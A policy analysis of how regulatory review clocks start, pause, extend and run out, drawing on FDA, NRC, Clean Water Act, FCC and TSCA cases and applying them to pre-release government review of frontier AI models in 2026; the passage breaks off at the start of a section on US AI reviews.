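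### Moderna's influenza vaccine

In February 2026 the FDA refused to file Moderna's application for mRNA-1010, a messenger RNA influenza vaccine, because of the established vaccine that Moderna had chosen as the comparator in its main trial. In the trial, 40,805 adults aged 50 and over received either mRNA-1010 or a licensed standard-dose influenza vaccine. However, a US federal advisory committee recommends high-dose or otherwise strengthened vaccines over the standard dose for people aged 65 and over.

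The FDA had known about the choice for almost two years. According to Moderna (2026), the biologics centre wrote in April 2024 that a standard-dose comparator "would be acceptable" but recommended one of the preferred vaccines for the older participants. The trial began that September. In August 2025, after the results were in, the centre told the company that the comparator would be a "significant issue during review" and asked for more analyses. Moderna supplied them, along with a smaller trial that compared its vaccine with a high-dose one in people aged 65 and over.

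On 3 February 2026 the FDA refused to file Moderna's application. The only reason it gave in its letter was that the comparator did not reflect "the best-available standard of care". The agency argued that the application therefore contained no "adequate and well-controlled" trial and was inadequate on its face. It also described the decision as consistent with its earlier advice. Moderna made the refusal public a week later and posted the full letter, which no company in the study by Chahal and colleagues had done.

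The medical case for the FDA's position is stronger than its procedural case. If doctors are supposed to give a 70-year-old the high-dose vaccine, it doesn't help them much to know that a new product beats the standard dose. A company can also make its product look better by comparing it with a weak rival. CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence*, an opinion article by an infectious disease specialist who opposed the refusal, quotes a senior FDA official saying at a press briefing that a company can "kind of rig the study" this way. Moderna's smaller trial only partly answered this concern, because it measured the immune response to the vaccines rather than how many people fell ill.

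Moderna replied that neither the regulation on adequate trials nor the FDA's guidance on influenza vaccines mentions the best available standard of care. It also pointed out that the FDA had approved two of the preferred vaccines for older people based on similar trials against a standard dose. According to the CIDRAP article, the vaccine did better than its comparator in both trials, with 26.6 percent fewer confirmed influenza cases in the larger one.

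The FDA's procedures mostly support Moderna. *SOPP 8404* (2025), from the FDA's biologics centre, lists "nuances of study design" among the problems to be decided after a full review. The procedure allows a refusal when critical data are missing, and in its letter the FDA in effect treated a trial with the wrong comparator as no trial at all. Almost any objection to the evidence can be reworded this way. A reviewer of AI models could likewise keep the clock from ever starting by declaring that badly chosen safety tests amount to no tests.

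The drug centre's rule about earlier warnings would not have justified the refusal either, even if it had applied to vaccines. The FDA had recommended a better comparator, but it had also called the standard dose acceptable, and its later reference to an issue "during review" suggests that it expected to review the submission. These quotations come from Moderna, which had every reason to choose ones that helped its case. Still, the critics could point to written advice, while the letter contained only an assertion that the decision was consistent with that advice.

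Under the centre's procedure, the director of the relevant review office signs refusal letters after briefing the centre's leaders, but Vinay Prasad, the head of the centre, signed this one himself. King & Spalding read this as a sign of unexpected involvement by the agency's leadership, though we can't infer from the signature what the reviewers had recommended.

Moderna met the FDA and proposed to split the application by age. The agency had accepted the amended version by 18 February, so Moderna did not have to file over protest. According to Pharmacy Times (2026), the company sought full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval, which allows sales while a further study is under way, for those aged 65 and over. AJMC's *FDA Reverses Course, Will Review Moderna’s mRNA Flu Vaccine* (2026) attributes the reversal to the talks and the new plan, while the CIDRAP article credits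 pressure from scientists and industry, and both probably contributed.

In June the FDA's outside advisers voted 9–0 that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks (Myshko, *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine*, 2026). On 5 August, its goal date, the agency approved the product as mFLUSIVA, on terms described in Harvard Health Publishing's *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine* (2026). The vaccine received full approval for people aged 50 to 64, based on the large trial. Its approval for older people was accelerated and, according to HCPLive's *mFLUSIVA Receives FDA Approval for Influenza in Adults 50 and Older* (2026), rested on the smaller trial of the immune response, so Moderna still has to confirm the benefit in another study.

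The FDA thus still had its concern about older people when it made the final decision, and could then address it precisely. The refusal had blocked the vaccine for everyone, even though the objection hardly applied to people under 65. A partial refusal might have fit better. When a company applies for several uses at once, the drug centre's manual allows staff to file the complete parts of the application and refuse the rest.

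The FDA's goal date for finishing Moderna's review seems to be about the same as if the agency had never refused the application. The company had used a voucher for a priority review, which is due six months after the filing date, and the goal of 5 August falls six months and two days after the refusal letter. Moderna got its review back in 15 days, while the companies in the 2021 study that resubmitted took a median of 182 days to send a new version.

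## What pauses, extends or restarts a review clock

Moderna and the FDA settled their dispute before the full review began, but a deadline can still move once a review is under way. A regulator may pause the clock and later resume the count where it stopped, add time while the clock keeps running, or discard the days already used and start a new period. Each method places the burden of the delay on different people.

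### Questions and holds

In a drug review, the clock keeps running while the company answers questions. The regulations in eCFR require FDA reviewers to make every reasonable effort to point out easily corrected problems promptly, so the company can fix them before the review period ends. Reviewers normally save major scientific problems for the complete response letter, because managers must consider those with the whole application. A minor answer doesn't change the goal date, but when the FDA (2008) rewrote its rules on late material, it kept the right to leave such an answer for the next round of review.

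A slow reply therefore hurts the company, which gives it a reason to reply quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's schedules also allow for several rounds of questions, and under Executive Order 14300 its new deadlines may pause only for a failure by the applicant.

If FDA reviewers need more information about a medical device submitted through the 510(k) process, the agency can put the submission on hold, and the company has up to 180 days to reply. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting days on hold. If it sends questions on day 60 and the company takes 120 days to answer, the agency has 30 days left and can still meet its goal by deciding 210 days after it received the submission.

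A hold prevents a company from using up the review time by delaying its answers, and it can let the company fix a problem that would otherwise lead to a refusal. But a reviewer who has fallen behind can also gain time by asking another question, and the 90-day figure won't include the delay. The FDA and the device industry partly address this with a separate goal for the average total time to a decision, which includes holds.

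Whether the clock stops while reviewers wait for an answer matters more when the review is short. If they ask a question on day 22 of a 30-day review and the answer takes a week, they will have one day left if the clock keeps running and eight if it stops.

### Major amendments and a worked calendar

A large addition to a drug application, called a major amendment, can extend the review deadline. Typical examples are the report of a major new clinical trial, a major reanalysis of trials already in the application, and a new safety programme that restricts how doctors and pharmacists may supply the drug.

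Suppose the FDA receives an application for a new molecular entity on 1 January 2026. It files the application 60 days later, on 2 March, and the goal date for a standard review is ten months after filing, on 2 January 2027. In November the company sends the results of another trial. Under the current user-fee agreement, which runs until the end of September 2027, the FDA may extend the goal date by three months, to 2 April 2027. It can do this only once in each review cycle, so another trial report in March would not move the date again.

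Under the 2008 rule, a major amendment extended the review only if it arrived in the last three months, which in this example means from early October. Presumably the FDA thought its reviewers could handle earlier amendments in the time they had. The current agreement allows an extension whenever the amendment arrives, so a trial report from April 2026 could delay a decision that was still more than eight months away. The FDA has agreed that, except in rare circumstances, it will extend a review only if the new material could resolve the remaining problems and lead to approval in the same cycle.

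If the FDA sends a complete response letter, the company can resubmit, which starts a new and shorter clock. The FDA aims to review a Class 1 resubmission within two months. Class 1 covers fairly small items such as final labelling, updated safety or stability data, and minor reanalyses. Anything larger is Class 2, which the FDA aims to review within six months.

| What happens | FDA's goal date |
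|---|---|
| No major amendment | 2 January 2027 |
| A major amendment, and the FDA extends the review | 2 April 2027 |
| Complete response letter on 2 January, Class 1 resubmission the same day | 2 March 2027 |
| Complete response letter on 2 January, Class 2 resubmission the same day | 2 July 2027 |

Few companies could resubmit on the same day, so the last two dates are the earliest possible. For a company with a late trial, the extension saves at least three months compared with a Class 2 resubmission. It also helps the FDA, because a decision on 2 April counts as on time. Patients wait longer than necessary if the drug works and the original application would have been good enough.

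Each application should list all the manufacturing sites. If the FDA finds that it needs to inspect a site missing from the list, it may also extend the goal by three months, the same as for a major amendment.

### Hoopa Valley and the yearly resubmission

A drug company may withdraw its application at any time before approval and submit it again later. The review then starts over, but because the company chose to withdraw, the FDA isn't using the withdrawal to escape a deadline. Withdrawal is more troublesome when the regulator wants it too, as in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court.

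The case arose under section 401 of the Clean Water Act. A company seeking a federal licence for a project that may discharge into protected waters must first ask the state to certify that the discharge will meet water quality requirements. The state has a reasonable period to act, at most one year after it receives the request. If it fails or refuses to act in that time, it waives its authority, and the federal agency can issue the licence without the certification.

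PacifiCorp, a power company, ran a series of dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. Its federal licence expired in 2006, and it kept operating on one-year licences while it sought a new licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Also in 2006, it asked both states for certification. In 2010 the company, the states and several other parties signed a settlement that aimed to remove dams by 2020, and they agreed to pause the water reviews. To keep the states from missing their deadline, PacifiCorp sent a one-page letter each year withdrawing its request and resubmitting it unchanged.

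The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the settlement. In 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their authority. FERC refused, reasoning that each resubmission was a separate request with its own one-year limit.

The court disagreed. The one-year limit applies to a particular request, so a truly new request might start a new year. But PacifiCorp had never meant to submit one, and the court found that its letters "were not new requests at all". The states had therefore waived their authority by failing to act within a year. The judges also knew that the problem went beyond the Klamath. When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, four of them for more than ten years.

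States fear that a strict limit will force them to decide on incomplete applications. The court said this concern didn't apply to PacifiCorp's request, which had been complete and ready for review for more than a decade. The court did not decide how different a request must be to restart the clock.

The result is a little odd, because PacifiCorp had agreed to every delay but only the states lost a legal power. FERC also warned that a waiver could cause further delay, since FERC would have to deny the licence and the plan to remove the dams would then need its own certifications. The decision makes more sense from the tribe's side, because a deadline also protects people who have no part in the deal. That is a good reason not to let the regulator and the applicant cancel the deadline between themselves.

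The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2019, according to the law firm Troutman's summary, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case*. FERC then repeatedly found waivers where a state had asked an applicant to withdraw and resubmit its application, but accepted that there might be exceptions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC's Clean Water Action Section 401 Waiver Analysis Continues to Evolve* (2021).

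States can still gain time by denying a request without prejudice, which lets the applicant file again. The D.C. Circuit held in Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC (2022) that a state acts in time if it issues such a denial. A new request then gets a new year. This can take just as long as a withdrawal, but the state has to refuse openly and give its reasons.

### What a request must contain to start the year

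The one-year limit runs from the day the state receives a request, so a state could gain time by deciding that what it received was not yet a valid request. In 2018 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, rejected New York's argument that the year began only when the state considered the application complete. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the Clean Water Act, has defined a valid request in three successive rules.

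| EPA rule | What the request must contain | May a state ask for withdrawal and resubmission? |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The items on a federal list | No |
| 2023 | The federal application and related water quality material, plus anything the state or Tribe requires in its own regulations | EPA took no position |
| 2026 | The items on a single federal list | No |

The 2023 rule took effect on 27 November 2023, according to EPA's *CWA Section 401 Regulatory Requirements*, and still applies. The EPA (2026) announced its replacement on 2 December 2026, and the new rule takes effect on 2 February 2027, according to ECOticias' *Some states and Tribes opposed it, but the EPA has finalized* (2026). The new rule largely returns to the 2020 approach. From that date, the year for review starts when the state or Tribe receives a request that is complete under the federal rule's definition.

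With a single list, an applicant can check for itself whether the clock has started, and a state can't delay the start by adding requirements. But the same list has to cover bridges, gas pipelines and dams. If a state needs a study of fish in a particular river and the list doesn't include one, the year runs while the applicant does the study. The Environmental Protection Network objected to the proposal's limits on timing in its *EPN Comments on Updating the Water Quality Certification Regulations* (2026), and asked the EPA to keep the 2023 rule, which it considered more flexible. That concern is reasonable, though a state without the necessary data may still be able to deny the request.

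The length of the period had also varied, since a year is only the maximum and a federal agency can set a shorter one. In *Establishing Reasonable Period of Time* (2024), FERC chose the full year from receipt for its own proceedings.

### NuScale's change of design

PacifiCorp resubmitted an unchanged request and called it new. NuScale, an Oregon reactor company, instead changed its product while the NRC was still reviewing the old version.

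At the end of 2016 NuScale applied for certification of a small reactor module that would generate 50 megawatts of electricity. The NRC docketed the application in March 2017. In June 2018 the company announced that the module could produce 60 megawatts, but it kept the 50-megawatt version in its application. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of that version in August 2020, and in November NuScale raised the figure again, to 77 megawatts.

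The certification of the 50-megawatt design took effect on 21 February 2023. By then NuScale's leading customer, a group of utilities based in Utah, had switched to the larger version. NuScale had filed a separate application for that version around the start of the year. The NRC docketed it in July 2023 and approved the design on 29 May 2025.

The new module produces over 50% more heat than the old one, so NuScale couldn't simply rely on its earlier analyses of cooling and accidents. The review clock started again from zero, but much of the design was familiar to the NRC's staff. The second review took about 22 months from docketing, roughly half as long as the first, which took about 41 months from docketing to the safety evaluation. The 22 months exclude the almost seven months between filing and docketing, and the NRC may also have become faster for other reasons.

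NuScale protected its schedule by leaving the larger output out of its first application, but the certificate it got was for a product that its main customer no longer wanted. If NuScale had changed the application in 2018, the staff would have had to redo part of their work, and the first approval would probably have come later but been more useful. An AI developer faces the same choice when a better checkpoint becomes available halfway through a review.

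### Where regulators draw the line

These cases suggest a rough rule that a clarification at most pauses the clock, substantial new evidence about the same product extends it, and a change to the product restarts some or all of the review. The effect seems to depend mostly on how much of the earlier work the reviewers would have to repeat.

The FDA relies partly on lists to sort changes. It divides resubmissions into two classes, separating small updates from new material that needs a longer review. The clearest limits on changes to the drug itself are in 21 CFR 314.60, in a provision on applications that rely partly on studies by others. While such an application is under review, the company may not amend it to cover a drug with a different active ingredient, dosage form or route of administration, or with a change in inactive ingredients that would require a new clinical study of safety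 or effectiveness. Any of these changes requires a new application, but the company may amend the existing one to add a different strength of the same drug.

A company that wants to turn its tablet into an injection therefore has to start again, even though the active ingredient is the same. The limits are a little crude, since a new strength can also raise safety questions, but a company can tell in advance whether a change will require it to start again. Under the Clean Water Act, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit declined to say how much a request must change to restart the clock, so applicants and states have to guess.

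For AI models, the easy cases are similar. A developer that explains how it ran a cyberattack test is only clarifying its submission, but one that trains the model for another month has changed the product, and reviewers need some reason to believe their earlier results still apply. A new system prompt is harder to classify. The weights stay the same, so a test of what the model can do without safeguards may remain valid, but reviewers would probably have to repeat their tests of which requests the released system refuses.

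## What happens when the regulator misses its deadline

A regulator may miss its deadline even when the rules on what starts and pauses the review clock are clear. In most regimes the applicant then keeps waiting, but in a few it may go ahead as if the regulator had approved the application.

### From no consequence to deemed approval

No law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines for new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, so a company whose goal date passes has to wait. Nuclear applicants are slightly better off because the ADVANCE Act requires the NRC to report long overruns to Congress. Delays can also cost agencies money. The EPA must refund a company's fee if it decides late on a new chemical, and fee caps make slow reviews costly for the NRC.

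None of this gives the applicant a decision, and it may have to sue to get one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, though the court normally leaves the decision itself to the agency. The applicant has to show that the delay is unreasonable, which is hard if the agency can point to more urgent work. Under some laws, once a set number of days has passed, the court presumes that the delay is unreasonable unless the regulator can justify it.

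Under deemed approval, an application is approved automatically if the regulator misses its deadline, so the applicant does not have to wait for a decision or go to court. The Clean Water Act's waiver is weaker, because a state that misses its deadline loses its veto but the project still needs a federal licence.

| Consequence | Example | The applicant's position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
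| None | New drugs | Still waiting |
| Report to the legislature | Some reactor licences | Still waiting, but Congress will hear about it |
| Fee refund | New chemicals | Still waiting, with its fee back |
| Court order to decide | Federal agencies in general | Can sue, but must show that the delay is unreasonable |
| Presumption of unreasonable delay | New wireless towers | Can sue, and the local government must justify the delay |
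| Deemed approval | Small changes to existing wireless towers | Can go ahead |

These rules are ordered by how much each helps the applicant, which can differ from how strongly each affects the regulator. For example, the FDA tries hard to meet its drug deadlines even though it has no legal duty to. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that missing them could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in user fees that pay for staff.

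### Wireless towers and antennas

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses both of the strongest consequences. Phone companies need permission from a city or county to put up towers and antennas, and local governments used to delay some of these requests for a long time. The requests now have deadlines, called shot clocks.

Deemed approval covers the simplest requests. Section 6409 of the Spectrum Act of 2012 requires local governments to approve a change to an existing tower or base station if it does not substantially alter the structure's physical dimensions. The FCC's rule, 47 CFR 1.6100, defines "substantially". For example, the height of a tower outside the public right-of-way can generally increase by 10 percent, or by enough to add one more row of antennas within 20 feet of the existing ones, whichever is greater. The local government has 60 days to check that the request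 qualifies. If it neither approves nor denies the request by then, the rule treats the request as granted, and the grant takes effect once the applicant notifies the local government in writing. Either side can still take the dispute to court.

The local government can pause this clock by telling the applicant that the request is incomplete. It must do so in writing within 30 days of receiving the request and list everything that is missing. The clock resumes when the applicant responds. If something on the list is still missing, the local government has 10 days to send another notice, but it can't add new items.

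Suppose a company files on 1 March and the city sends a proper notice on 21 March, after 20 days. The company supplies the documents on 15 April. The city then has its remaining 40 days, until 25 May. If the city had waited until 5 April to send the notice, the clock would have kept running and the deadline would have been 30 April.

These limits make it hard for a city to gain time by repeatedly finding gaps in an application. The FCC's rule on attaching equipment to utility poles goes further. A utility has 10 business days to say whether an application is complete. If it doesn't respond, or calls the application incomplete without giving a reason, the application is treated as complete. This default is much milder than deemed approval because it starts the review without deciding the outcome.

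For other siting requests, federal law only requires local governments to act "within a reasonable period of time after the request is duly filed", as quoted in the Supreme Court's *City of Arlington, Tex. v. FCC* (2013). In 2009 the FCC declared that it would presume a reasonable period to be 90 days for adding an antenna to an existing tower and 150 days for anything else. If the local government takes longer, the applicant can sue, as Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Confirms the FCC’s Ability* explains, but the government may persuade the judge that a difficult application needed more time. In 2018 the FCC added shorter periods of 60 and 90 days for small antennas. For these, a timely first notice that the application is incomplete resets the clock to zero instead of pausing it.

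Two Texas cities, Arlington and San Antonio, argued that Congress had never given the FCC the power to set such periods. They lost in the Supreme Court, six to three. According to Willamette Law Online's *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Court held that courts must apply the *Chevron* framework even when an agency interprets the limits of its own authority. Under *Chevron*, a court accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The justices did not decide whether 90 or 150 days was sensible.

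The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 but left earlier decisions based on it in place. An agency that read a vague statutory phrase as a specific number of days would now have a harder time defending that reading in court. A legislature that wants a deadline for AI reviews would therefore do better to write both the number of days and the consequence of missing the deadline into the statute.

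Deemed approval does little harm in the wireless case because the city had to approve a qualifying request anyway. The worst likely outcome is an ugly or badly placed antenna, which the city can ask a court to have removed. The FCC also grants some routine filings automatically on a set date unless it tells the applicant otherwise, under *47 C.F.R. § 1.10014*. Neither example is much evidence about how deemed approval would work for products that could injure many people.

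### Clinical trials can begin after 30 days

The FDA uses this kind of default for a much riskier activity, testing unapproved drugs on people. A company first sends the agency an investigational new drug application with its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. Under 21 CFR 312.40, the company may begin the trial without a letter of approval 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold.

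The FDA can impose a hold on an early trial if, for example, participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, the doctors running the trial are not qualified, or the application has too little information to assess the risks. It can do this by telephone and explain its reasons in writing later. Once the company has dealt with every problem, the FDA has 30 days to respond. If the FDA misses that deadline, the company can no longer treat silence as permission, and the trial can't start until the agency says so.

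Letting a drug trial start by default is easier to defend than letting a product go on sale by default. A first trial often involves only a few dozen people, who must give informed consent, and an ethics board must separately approve it. The company has to report serious unexpected reactions, and the FDA can stop the trial at any time. A later hold can't help a participant who has already died, but an overlooked danger reaches far fewer people in a trial than it would in pharmacies. The FDA can also prevent the default with relatively little effort. If its reviewers find a serious problem on day 29, they can block the trial with a phone call, whereas a regulator that first had to win a court case would probably be too late.

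### New chemicals before and after 2016

New industrial chemicals in the United States are the most useful case for seeing what happens when a missed deadline stops counting as approval, because the law made that change in 2016. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company to notify the EPA before it makes or imports a new chemical. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that under the old law the company could start production 90 days after the notice unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Since the 2016 amendments, the company has had to wait until the EPA makes a formal finding on the chemical's risk and takes any protective steps the finding requires.

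Before the change, the EPA made such findings for only about 20 percent of new chemicals. It dropped the other 80 percent from review and let them go to market, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Staff may have looked at a dropped chemical and seen no reason for concern, but the law didn't require them to say so. The EPA says the amendments increased its workload about fivefold, and its funding for this work stayed roughly level for the next six years.

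The 90-day limit survived the change, but the EPA rarely meets it. The GAO found that, of the reviews completed from 2017 through 2022, the agency typically finished less than 10 percent on time. The EPA's own figures show how the work piled up:

| Fiscal year | Valid notices received | Reviews completed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 |
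| 2021 | 237 | 184 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 |

From 2021 to 2023 the EPA received 666 notices and cleared 476. On 1 August 2025 it had 427 pending. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's lobby group, counts 453 pending on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day limit and 307 had been pending for more than a year. Not all of the delay is due to the EPA. In the agency's 2025 count, 133 of the 427 were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order, and the industry's total probably includes similar cases.

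The number of notices also fell by more than half between 2018 and 2019 and hasn't recovered. The industry blames slow and unpredictable reviews. That is plausible, though companies may also have held back chemicals they expected to fail a stricter review.

The penalty for lateness is small. The EPA must refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay, and must still make the finding. The standard fee, set in 2024, is $37,000, which is little compared with the cost of an idle chemical plant. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that the EPA often gets the applicant's permission to run past even the extended limit of 180 days, and a company that has agreed to wait presumably can't claim a refund. By early 2023 the EPA had formally extended a review only once since the amendments. A private agreement is much more convenient than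 a formal extension, which requires published reasons that a court can review.

A refund also takes away money that the agency could have used to hire reviewers. The EPA told the GAO that a lack of staff and money was the main reason for its delays. The GAO partly disagreed, criticising the agency's workforce planning in 2023 and blaming the lack of a standardised review process in its 2025 report, according to Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*. Congress extended the EPA's authority to charge fees in an act signed on 2 September 2026, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, while committees in both houses were still discussing wider changes to the law.

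Under the slower system, 1,036 (45 percent) of the 2,321 notices that the EPA closed between the amendments and August 2025 ended with restrictions on how companies could make or use the chemical. Another 787 ended without restrictions, companies withdrew 475, and the EPA blocked 23, although a court later overturned nine of those orders. Under the old law, at most about a fifth of new chemicals could have ended up with restrictions, because the EPA made no finding on the rest. These figures can't show how many of the restrictions prevented harm, and some may have been overcautious. But they suggest that the old default let through many chemicals on which a full review would have imposed conditions.

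### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A deadline can also do harm when the regulator meets it. The best-known evidence comes from *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They studied new molecular entities that the FDA approved from 1950 to 2005 and found that approvals clustered just before the user-fee deadlines that began in 1992. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

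Drugs in the near-deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. They had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 3.3 times the odds of having at least one dosage form discontinued by the manufacturer. The estimates were imprecise because withdrawals and new warnings are rare. For safety withdrawals, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

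The FDA objected at once, saying it could not reproduce the numbers. A senior official also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the comparison group was small and perhaps unusual. FDA economist Clark Nardinelli set out the agency's case in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his co-authors replied in July 2008 with a corrected analysis that still found the link, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

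Four years later, Carpenter and colleagues revisited the question with data up to 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak. The safety analysis covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. Approval in the two months before the deadline was associated with 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The odds ratio for discontinued dosage forms had fallen to 1.54 and was no longer statistically significant.

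The same lead author ran both studies, so independent evidence is more useful than another correction. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems emerged for 32 percent of them after approval. Products approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of these problems, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05. Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others.

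This last result makes it hard to attribute the safety problems to speed alone. Drugs with easy applications may pass quickly and turn out safe, while those with difficult applications take until the deadline and would have caused more problems anyway. The adjustments in the 2012 study reduce this problem, but they can't account for reviewers' private doubts about a drug, which aren't recorded in any dataset.

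*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern around dates unrelated to how hard a drug is to assess. Approvals around the world surge at the end of each month, before national holidays and in December, and the drugs approved in these surges have more serious side effects. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that December accounts for about 20 percent of approvals, compared with about 8 percent if they were spread evenly. The pattern makes a rush effect more believable. It also means that abolishing official deadlines would not end rushing, because regulators create informal ones.

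None of these studies tests deemed approval, because the FDA could keep a drug off the market even after missing its deadline. They also cover only approved drugs. A regulator that would lose control of a product at the deadline might rush its decision, which could as easily be a refusal as an approval.

Deadlines also had benefits that don't show up in a count of safety problems. The average FDA review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, although the fees also paid for many more reviewers. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) makes the general case that earlier access to good drugs can save lives.

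### Default release when the harm may be irreversible

The main argument for default release is that a regulator shouldn't be able to ban something by doing nothing. An applicant can answer or appeal the reasons for a refusal, but it can't do either if the regulator never gives a decision. Default release also puts the burden of understaffing on the government, which can hire more reviewers, rather than on the applicant, which can't. In the new-chemicals programme, where the only penalty for missing the deadline is a refund, reviews can run long past it.

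Default approval is risky because a missed deadline doesn't show whether a product is safe. The hardest cases are probably the ones that run late, so default approval would tend to release the products that most needed more work. An applicant might also benefit from answering the regulator's questions slowly, unless the clock stops while the regulator waits.

Whether to release a product before its overdue review is finished can depend on how well a recall would work. As an invented example, suppose finishing the review would take another 60 days and each day of delay costs society $1 million, or $60 million in all. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance the product has a flaw that the review would catch and that would otherwise do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage from releasing it unreviewed is $100 million, so waiting is better. If the company could withdraw the product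 after a tenth of the damage, the expected damage would fall to $10 million, and releasing it would be better.

The United States once had default release for drugs. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She found the evidence of safety too weak and kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that the FDA must approve a new drug before it can be sold.

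Kelsey's case gives some support to both sides. Approval by default would have let through a disastrous product if she had not used the completeness check to get more time. But a regulator with worse judgement could use the same method to block a good drug indefinitely.

### De Mooy's proposal for frontier AI

Executive Order 14409 sets a review period of up to 30 days for AI models but doesn't specify what happens when that period ends. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes making release the default. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but she worries that without fixed limits, the review depends on the White House's discretion and on developers' relationships with it.

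Under her proposal, the government would set a maximum review period, and the developer could release the model once that period ended. To keep restricting the model after that, the government would have to invoke a defined legal authority and state its reasons. Every review would end in one of five outcomes, with a written explanation: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. If the reviewing body failed to report on its work, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures could end its mandate unless Congress renewed it.

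A written default allowing release after the deadline would change less on paper than it seems to, because the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. A developer that has taken part voluntarily can already release its model when the 30 days are over. But a company may be reluctant to do so while officials are still asking it to wait. A written default would make it easier to go ahead and would force officials who object to say so openly.

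The most serious objection is that some releases can't be reversed. If a developer publishes a model's weights before reviewers have finished, anyone can copy them, and no later order will get the copies back. The requirement to name a legal authority makes this worse, because Congress has passed no law for holding back a dangerous AI model. De Mooy notes that the government can't simply force companies to hand over their models. When it wanted Anthropic's most advanced models withdrawn in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress designed for a different purpose. If no existing law fitted the danger, a model would be released by default even though reviewers considered it unsafe.

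A bounded delay partly answers this objection, since reviewers with a specific open question could ask for more time before the deadline passes. But the proposal doesn't say how long such a delay may last or how often the government may repeat it. Without limits, the government could keep extending the review, and the default might never take effect. Allowing only one extension of fixed length, like the FDA's three months for a major amendment, would prevent this.

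Default release is much easier to accept for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can tighten its safeguards or switch the model off, although it can't undo a cyberattack already carried out with the model's help. For these models, the government could make the default a limited deployment to a small group of vetted users, with continued monitoring, instead of full release. The FDA's 30-day rule similarly lets a company start a trial but not sell the drug. The argument for requiring approval before release is stronger for open weights, but the new-chemicals programme suggests that such a rule needs enough reviewers and a penalty large enough to matter to the agency.

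## How the US pre-release reviews of 2026 handled the clock

Executive Order 14409 does not specify when its 30 days begin or what happens when they end. The government's two largest interventions of mid-2026 concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both came before the agencies had finished the framework the order called for, so officials and companies settled the timing case by case.

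### Counting back from the launch

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the testing process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could find out whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

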